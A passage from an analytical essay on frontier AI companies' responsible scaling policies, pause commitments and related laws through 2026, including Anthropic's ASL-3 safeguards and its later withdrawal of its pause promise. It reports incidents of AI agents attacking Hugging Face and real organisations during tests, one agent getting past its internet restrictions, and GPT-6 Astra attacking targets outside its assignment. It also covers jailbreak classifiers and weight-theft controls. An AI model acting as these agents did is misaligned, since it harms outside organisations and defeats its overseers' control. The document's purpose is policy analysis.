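METR counted whether an element was present, and it warns that some policies differ substantially. The eight conditions for halting development range from firm promises to a passing mention. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, must restrict deployment if it can't prevent misuse and pause development if it can't secure the model. Microsoft will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. NVIDIA, which mainly makes AI chips, refers only to "mechanisms to pause development when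 necessary".

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, has an unusual rule. If its models score above 50% on a public programming benchmark before it has adequate tests for dangerous abilities, it will halt development until the tests are ready. ARC Evals' proposal didn't include a stop for missing tests. Without one, a company with poor tests might never find a reason to stop.

Meta will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk. Read literally, "uniquely" could exclude a model that does only what a rival's model already does. Amazon compares its models with publicly available research and tools, which might have a similar effect. Either policy's wording could work as an escape clause, though neither company calls it one.

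Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have conditions for halting a model's deployment but not its development. xAI will release a model if it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lies less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders could check these limits fairly easily, but the second is very lenient.

Autonomous replication and adaptation has almost disappeared as a separate threshold. Of the twelve companies, only Magic lists it among the dangers its policy covers. Anthropic reduced it to a checkpoint, and OpenAI made it a research topic that doesn't trigger safeguards. Several others cover related dangers, such as loss of control. AI research done by AI has become a common threshold. The change may be sensible, because an AI system that speeds up AI research might be dangerous sooner than one that copies itself.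 But it means companies have largely replaced the example for which the proposal's backers had the most developed tests.

### Summit promises

In 2023 the British government had only asked companies for policies on "responsible capability scaling". At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish how they would test for and reduce severe risks from their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below their thresholds.

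Companies from several countries accepted this conditional pause within eight months of ARC Evals' post. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them, and breaking the promise carries no legal penalty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that hadn't published a framework, including the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

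### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must test each model throughout its life, with methods good enough to bring out its full abilities. They must also send the EU's AI Office updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, or soon won't be, they must fix this before they proceed.

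The last requirement comes closer than any other in these laws to ARC Evals' "response". It covers development as well as release and applies before the company reaches the limit. The company still decides what is acceptable, as in the voluntary policies, but a regulator can read and challenge its reasoning, which is more than the Seoul commitments provide.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors and review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The provisions on halting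 that METR quotes require only the review, and don't require a developer to stop if it goes badly.

SB 53 may still lead to a pause indirectly. If a developer's framework says it will pause at a threshold, the duty to comply with the framework makes that promise legally binding. The same duty gives the developer a reason to leave the promise out. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate compliance framework for its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May on how its practices match California and European laws. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and said that this framework included internal practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore keep its most demanding promises in a document with less legal force, though courts would decide how much force each document has.

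California's law also covers much smaller disasters than Anthropic's first policy did. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's policy addressed disasters causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. On this point, ARC Evals was right to predict that outsiders would want higher standards than companies set for themselves.

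New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on written safety frameworks and reports to the state, as SB 53 does.

| Text | Written policy | Tests | Disclosure | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK request, 2023 | Requested | Requested | Requested | Left to the companies |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised in the extreme case |
| EU code of practice | Required of signatories | Required, with a standard for quality | Reports to the AI Office | Signatories must find the risk acceptable before proceeding |
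| California, SB 53 | Required | Required as part of the company's framework | To the public and the state | Only if the company's own framework includes one |

### The legitimation charge

In a 2023 reply to Hubinger's essay, Akash Wasil wrote that suspicious readers might take the proposal to mean "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time". He wasn't convinced that anyone was deliberately trying to dilute the debate. Campos, posting as simeon_c, thought the format let companies oversell their efforts. If these critics were right, we would expect companies and lawmakers to have adopted the parts that make development look responsible and avoided the parts that could interrupt it.

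Companies and lawmakers adopted parts of the proposal. All twelve companies have deployment safeguards and some kind of oversight, which a company needs anyway to sell its models to cautious customers. Fewer have conditions for halting development, and the strongest developers attached exceptions relating to rivals. Lawmakers mostly required documents and reports. Several companies agreed to something much weaker than stopping at dangerous thresholds, though an official could reasonably believe that the industry had agreed to stop.

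Others adopted the proposal's commitment to stop development, which is hard to explain if the proposal was only good publicity. Microsoft, Meta and G42 promised in fairly plain words to stop developing a model under certain conditions, and the EU included a similar condition in its code. A company that wanted only a respectable document could have written a policy like Cohere's, which has no thresholds and no commitment to stop. The promises may have been easy to make, since most of these companies could expect others to reach the dangerous abilities first. How much they were willing to give up has to be judged from what they did when their models neared the limits, not from the wording of their policies.

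The charge is also that the policies satisfied people who would otherwise have demanded a halt. Public calls to slow down continued, including the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of OpenAI's post, reports that by December the company itself was proposing limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check. It argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, the problem the escape clauses were meant to address.

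RSPs didn't end the argument for slowing down, and one of their main adopters later asked for a shared version. This is evidence against the strongest form of the charge, that the policies made further demands seem unnecessary. The evidence is weak because models also became much more capable over these years, which could have sustained the calls for a slowdown whatever the companies had published. A campaign can also continue for years without getting a law passed.

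### What lawmakers would have done otherwise

Even a complete collection of policies and laws would not show whether RSPs made stricter laws less likely. Governments were already working on AI policy when Anthropic published its first RSP, which drew partly on "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. Companies and governments influenced each other, so a similarity between a company's policy and a later law doesn't prove that lawmakers took the idea from the company.

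California's law does not require a stop, and its text is consistent with at least three explanations. Legislators may have thought the companies' own promises were enough, as the critics feared. They may have wanted to require a stop but lacked the votes, so a disclosure law was the most they could get. Or they may never have considered requiring a stop.

European and Californian officials could read the same company policies, but only the Europeans included a condition for proceeding with development. Company policies therefore didn't prevent European officials from asking for more. This comparison is limited, though, because the two governments differ in many other ways, and the Europeans might have gone even further if companies had published nothing.

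Drafts, hearing transcripts and lobbying records would be better evidence than the finished laws, which can't show how sponsors used company policies. If a bill's sponsors removed a requirement that developers stop at a threshold because companies already had policies, that would support the critics. If they cited a company's policy to show that the requirement was practical, that would support Christiano and Hubinger.

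## What companies did when their models neared the limits

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, twenty months after publishing its policy. OpenAI reached a similar point that July, and in August 2026 it came up against the highest threshold in its framework. Each time, the company acted because it couldn't rule out that its model had crossed the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

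Anthropic's threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use such weapons.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had stayed far enough below the threshold, although it did better than earlier models on some tasks that stand in for steps in weapons work. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better still, and some outside specialists who tested it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any other model they had tested. The Future of Life Institute (2025), in a comparison of seven companies' testing, described a small trial that Anthropic had also run. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources,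 while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The Institute listed no such trial for the other six.

None of this settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic launched it under ASL-3 as a precaution and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. The uncertainty didn't lead Anthropic to halt training or delay the release. After launching 3.7 Sonnet, it had decided to give its next most advanced model the stricter safeguards whether or not it had established a need for them, so it was already preparing them when it got the worrying results. Defenders of conditional pauses had wanted companies to prepare early like this, but because Anthropic did, the case doesn't show whether it would have stopped if it had been unprepared.

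Anthropic's main safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, specialized language models that check users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To train them, Anthropic wrote down which uses it prohibits, which are clearly fine, and which are legitimate but close to the danger, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. They target "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's refusals, because someone building a weapon would need help many times over weeks or months. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find such jailbreaks, and it exempts some vetted customers, such as researchers with legitimate needs.

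To protect the weights, Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes a large model's weights slow to steal. For example, if the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and a thief could remove only 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, the theft would take 100 days. These controls mainly target sophisticated non-state attackers, a lower standard than the stricter of the two in ARC Evals' bioweapon example.

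### Whether the policy drove the work

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had developed its classifiers to comply with the policy. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, gave more detail in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He believes Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it, and it also helped coordinate the rest of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers. Other staff had to answer customers whose harmless questions the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that offer Claude to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities. Because the policy made the goal official, an employee who wanted to weaken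 a filter knew the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

Karnofsky helped invent RSPs, so he has a motive to think they work, but his account includes criticism. He was unsure whether the work on jailbreaks deserved the effort it took, and he worried that the focus on protecting model weights had led the company to neglect more ordinary security. He was well placed to see why colleagues acted as they did, and no outsider has comparable evidence. His account is good evidence for ARC Evals' prediction that a company that names its limits will work harder on safeguards.

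Coordination also failed on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where people rate the model's answers to help train it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the blocking classifiers didn't run there from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic itself disclosed that about 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. For eleven months, the company thought it was meeting its own standard while these users were outside its main safeguard, and its policy had not caused anyone to notice sooner.

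### The commitments that changed before the launch

Anthropic removed protection against "sophisticated" insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. Anthropic called this a minor revision. One critic replied that the exclusion might cover a large share of the technical staff, and that criminal groups often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. The critic suspected that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, so the company might have been violating its own policy before the change. The critic also allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and thought most other companies had worse policies.

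Karnofsky's later account supports part of the suspicion. Some people at Anthropic had believed that the ASL-3 standard required the company to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others had taken the standard not to cover such employees, and he thought Anthropic probably met that easier standard even without its limits on outgoing data. Just before the launch, the company adopted the easier reading. This doesn't show that it broke the policy, but it does show how a company can avoid a pause by choosing a less demanding interpretation of its own requirements.

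Garrison Lovely, a journalist, pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise about defining ASL-4. By the time it launched Opus 4, it had published thresholds for that level but not the tests for early warning signs it had promised with them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, saying the board has to approve changes after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. After publication, Lovely acknowledged that a marked-up copy of the policy on Anthropic's website discussed the change, though the main list of revisions didn't mention it.

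Anthropic withdrew this promise seven months before the launch, so the withdrawal is a weaker example of a last-minute change than the one about insiders. It still mattered, because outsiders would have known from the ASL-4 tests, in advance, what result should worry the company next.

### The grey zone in biology

The uncertainty about Opus 4 remained nine months after its launch, when Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic had been unable to make a good enough case that the biological risk was low, but still lacked compelling evidence that it was high. He called this a "grey zone".

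An easy test can rule out a danger in a weak model but can't establish it in a strong one. If a model can't answer exam questions about growing viruses, it is unlikely to teach a beginner how to do it. By early 2025, however, a model from OpenAI had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a METR (2026) post by a co-author of a laboratory trial. Testers could no longer rely on a failed exam to rule out the danger. But a model that passes may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, who has to keep cells alive and free of contamination and may not recognise a wrong answer.

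*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The trial centered on three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

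Four people in the group with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through the steps of most tasks. They struggled most with the DNA task, because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

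The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, such as a rise in the true completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. When the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

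The tasks would also have been easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the steps separately. But a determined person might learn to use the models better than the participants did, 40% of whom never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

Another study that month tested novices on biology problems at a computer. AI made them about four times as accurate, according to *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compared the two studies. A company could cite one result as reassurance and the other as a warning without misstating what the researchers measured.

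More data can narrow the zone. The laboratory result surprised most experts, and METR's author reported that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they learned the result and saw one another's forecasts. But data alone can't close the zone, because Anthropic's threshold has no number. If "significantly" helping a beginner meant doubling the chance of success, the estimate of 1.4 would suggest that mid-2025 models fell short of the threshold, though they might still have crossed it. If it meant any real improvement, they probably had crossed it. Campos had complained in 2023 that the policies left out this kind of figure.

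The other difficulty is time, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and four new leading models came out while participants were in the laboratory. METR's author suggested running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still informative. The author considered the shortage of skilled people a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost. The author also thought companies should have safeguards working before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to build.

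Anthropic has said it supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" with ambiguous results. It may have meant Hong and colleagues' trial, but the public evidence is inconclusive. Hong and colleagues thanked four Anthropic employees for help with design and operations, and one of their funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. But they also thanked staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and they didn't name Anthropic as a direct funder. On 24 February 2026, six days after the date on their paper, Karnofsky called the results of Anthropic's trial "forthcoming". He may have written that earlier or meant a different trial.

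A company can act even when it is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over the threshold, at a cost it later called reasonable. But because it was uncertain, it had only a weak argument for asking other companies or governments to do the same. ARC Evals had counted on agreement over test results, and in biology that agreement didn't come about.

### Staying below the next threshold

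Companies find it harder to take a precaution when it requires them to stop. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it would have had to slow down or pause unilaterally if it declared that a model had reached the most dangerous levels for biology or AI research. Karnofsky wrote that he had felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

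He couldn't have been a neutral judge of those decisions, and the ones that outsiders can examine were close. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a lower threshold, for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain in writing the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a related claim in Anthropic's first Risk Report, that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It found significant problems with the rigour of the argument and concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. METR didn't conclude that the risk was high, so this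 was another case in the grey zone, this time in AI research.

Anthropic faced another close decision in June, over biology. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. It had revised that threshold two weeks earlier, saying the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. The timing resembles that of the 2025 change about insiders, but it doesn't show that the revision decided the result.

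### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's early cases look much like that of Opus 4. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) described this as a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, treating it as High in cybersecurity. It released both with the safeguards its framework required at that level.

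OpenAI had promised to halt development at the next threshold, "Critical", until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released, was Critical in cybersecurity. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. Work that met them could continue.

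On 1 September OpenAI formally classified Astra as its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, 27 days after its first warning, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT's paying users to follow. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers may use Astra's full abilities.

This is the clearest case so far of a company stopping something because of a threshold in its policy, though OpenAI paused only part of its work on one model and released that model within a month. Whether this kept the promise to halt development depends on whether the safeguards were adequate, which OpenAI judged itself. Later evidence confirmed that the safeguards mattered a great deal. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the UK's AI Security Institute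 had tested a pre-release version with the cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows what the model might do without those classifiers, but it did not measure how well the released version's safeguards work.

### Pauses after incidents

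The larger pauses of 2026 followed incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR later investigated the attack. After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

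On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cyber tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused more of its work in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced that it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Press Trust of India (2026) attributed the pause to this incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, whereas the Associated Press connected it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI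 said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

| Case | What set it off | What stopped | Position in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Threshold the company couldn't rule out | Nothing | ASL-3 safeguards still in use |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Threshold the company couldn't rule out | Internal work that didn't meet stricter controls | Released, with hacking abilities restricted |
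| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face | Training to prepare the latest models for release, and the largest planned run | Resumed |
| Anthropic's training environments, summer 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Outside cyber tests and the riskier environments | A pause of several weeks, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | Agent that evaded internet restrictions | Training, testing and use with tools | No restart reported |

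The division isn't exact. OpenAI warned about Astra eleven days before it announced the August training pause, so worry about the threshold may have contributed to the pause. The company also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model hadn't reliably stayed within what testers had authorised it to do. That delay followed from what Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation, not a dangerous-capability evaluation.

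An incident makes a pause easier to defend. After the attack on Hugging Face, nobody inside OpenAI could reasonably claim that the danger was hypothetical, and outsiders knew about the attack too. Under a threshold, a company has to stop before anything has gone wrong, based on tests that its own staff may find unconvincing. In the summer of 2026, however, the companies learned of some of the most serious failures only once they had happened, and at least two of these happened while the agents were taking the tests.

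OpenAI voluntarily stopped training twice in two months while competitors kept working, which counts against the view that a leading company will never do so. It's much harder to credit OpenAI's policy for these pauses, because a company with no framework might also have stopped after its agents attacked another business, out of fear of lawsuits, regulators or further damage. Anthropic's ASL-3 work is better evidence of an RSP's influence, since the company had no public accident to react to and built the safeguards because its policy called for them.

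Neither company has yet had to give up much for long. Anthropic could afford its classifiers, and OpenAI's August pauses ended within weeks. The September pause could become more expensive, because OpenAI gave no date for ending it and much of what its customers pay for involves models that use tools. OpenAI also gave no measurable condition for resuming. It will decide for itself when it is confident enough, and its incentive to decide that it is grows with each week of waiting.

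## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a rewritten third version that gave up its promise to pause. It had not yet declared any model to be above the thresholds that would probably have forced it to stop. Much of the 2023 dispute had been about the policy's first version, so the fate of the promise is the closest thing there is to a test of who was right. Seven months after Anthropic's change, OpenAI stopped much of the work on its most capable models.

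### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops that description. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

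Anthropic also stopped defining AI Safety Levels for future models. It had specified little about ASL-4 and above, though people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed hackers. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. For more dangerous capabilities, it now describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, but not how to make it, because it had found fixed lists of controls too rigid.

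The stricter requirements survive as recommendations to the whole industry, next to a shorter list of things Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do.

| Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
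| Helping expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend the ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that the models won't make a later catastrophe much more likely |
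| Automating the work of top research teams | Security research, central records of AI development, checks on the models' behaviour | A strong argument covering state-backed users, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

SL4, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND, means protection against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such forecast for new weapons or automated research. For automated research, it recommends controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on how staff use the models. Anthropic itself promises much less than this, only to keep detailed logs and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour.

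Two new kinds of document are supposed to make up for the withdrawn commitment. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments". Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. In each report, the company must estimate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's essay about the change, pointed out that the policy doesn't require the executives who approve a report to act on that estimate, so they could conclude that the risks outweigh the benefits and still go ahead.

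Anthropic promised outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether either condition applies. Karnofsky wrote that he would have liked the requirement to apply earlier. He explained that it didn't because a reviewer would see secrets and could criticise the company with great authority, Anthropic had almost no experience with such reviews, and few organisations were both competent and unconnected to its staff. Anthropic was already voluntarily arranging a review of its first report.

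### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay, both concerning highly capable models. Anthropic at first defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
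- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to copy any rival's better safeguard if it could do so at similar cost, but it did not promise to delay for this.

These conditions leave a large gap. If Anthropic and two rivals all had highly capable models, and one rival was careful and the other careless, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic wouldn't be in the lead and not all of its competitors would be careful. Even when Anthropic is ahead, the delay can last only as long as its lead. If it were six months ahead and the safety work needed a year, the promise would expire halfway through. And because Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secret work before it has to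 stop, uncertainty usually leaves it free to continue.

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's starting point has changed. Under the old policy, it began with strict safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, which leaves the decision open. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. This makes oversight more independent, since the company's executives no longer decide alone whether anyone else reads the full report.

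The July revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a longer definition of the automated-research threshold, which also determines what counts as highly capable. A model now crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses if AI progress speeds up dramatically, which Anthropic takes to mean twice the normal rate, for reasons that probably include automated research.

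Anthropic illustrates a doubling of progress with effective computation. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each grow threefold in a normal year, effective computation grows ninefold. Doubled progress would fit two such years into one, so effective computation would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

The threshold depends on the overall pace of progress, not on how much AI contributed to it. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth to threefold a year, but AI tools brought it back to ninefold. By Anthropic's measure, the tools have doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold growth is two years of threefold growth in one. But the overall pace is normal, so the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably stay steady, and that the threshold is meant to detect AI improving itself at a runaway pace. That is a sensible thing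 to look for, but it means Anthropic's promises to delay could have no effect while AI does much of the company's research.

### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025. He thought the old policy had design faults, and wrote that he was excited about the rewrite. He also wrote that he wasn't responding to a sudden rise in danger or a recent loss of hope for regulation.

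Karnofsky's argument starts with the higher safety levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that it amounted to a pause. Anthropic could have defined the two levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

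RAND's report supports part of this, describing SL5, security against the most capable attackers' top-priority operations, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic's new recommendations mostly ask for something near SL4, and for that level readers have to rely on Karnofsky's judgement. Oliver Habryka, one of the policy's most persistent critics, lends him some unexpected support. Habryka, who describes his background in computer security as amateur, had told people for years that Anthropic couldn't protect against states and would change the requirement before it fell due.

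Karnofsky also thought that impossible targets led to poor plans. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3, which was hard but achievable. With ASL-4, they could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. He compared this to running five kilometres, where trying for a personal record produces a faster time than trying for a world record.

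He had also felt pressure to find that models were still below a threshold when crossing it would have meant a halt. He wanted Anthropic to be able to report a danger without having to halt under its own policy.

He thought a halt in the grey zone would do the public little good, because Anthropic couldn't yet convince anyone else of the danger. He expected that if it stopped then, outsiders would think it deluded and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also rejected the idea that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer to slow down but nobody dares go first. He wrote that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

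Karnofsky didn't rule out a unilateral pause. He said he had a private document on when one might be right, but didn't trust himself to turn it into a commitment that would hold up.

He considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic had to use its escape clause. He decided against it, partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans to follow, and partly because he expected nobody to react when Anthropic used the clause. Other developers would then learn that a company can drop inconvenient commitments without consequence.

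A commenter objected that the promise should be judged by its influence on rivals beforehand, since everyone knew in advance that pausing during a race would look like a bad idea. The threat of nuclear retaliation works the same way, even though carrying it out would help nobody. This is a good objection, but its strength depends on how likely rivals were to respond. Let p be the chance that a believable promise leads them to stop as well, G the gain if they do, and L the loss if Anthropic stops alone. The promise is worth making if p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p must exceed L / (G + L). If G is four times L, a chance above 20% is enough. Karnofsky evidently thinks the real chance is far lower. The commenter replied, in effect, that nobody can know, because Anthropic's promise was never believable enough to test it.

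The calculation leaves out the old policy's effect on Anthropic's own staff, which Karnofsky valued most about it, and the damage he thought the policy did to the company's assessments.

Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from that damage, arguing that a company can't govern itself if the threat of a halt tempts it to play down its models' abilities. Removing the halt, the commenter said, removes the temptation by leaving the company free to release dangerous models. Karnofsky answered that he had meant ordinary psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. That answers the charge of misconduct, but the reluctance will remain if Anthropic ever has to write that its own product is too dangerous to justify.

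### "Not a core goal"

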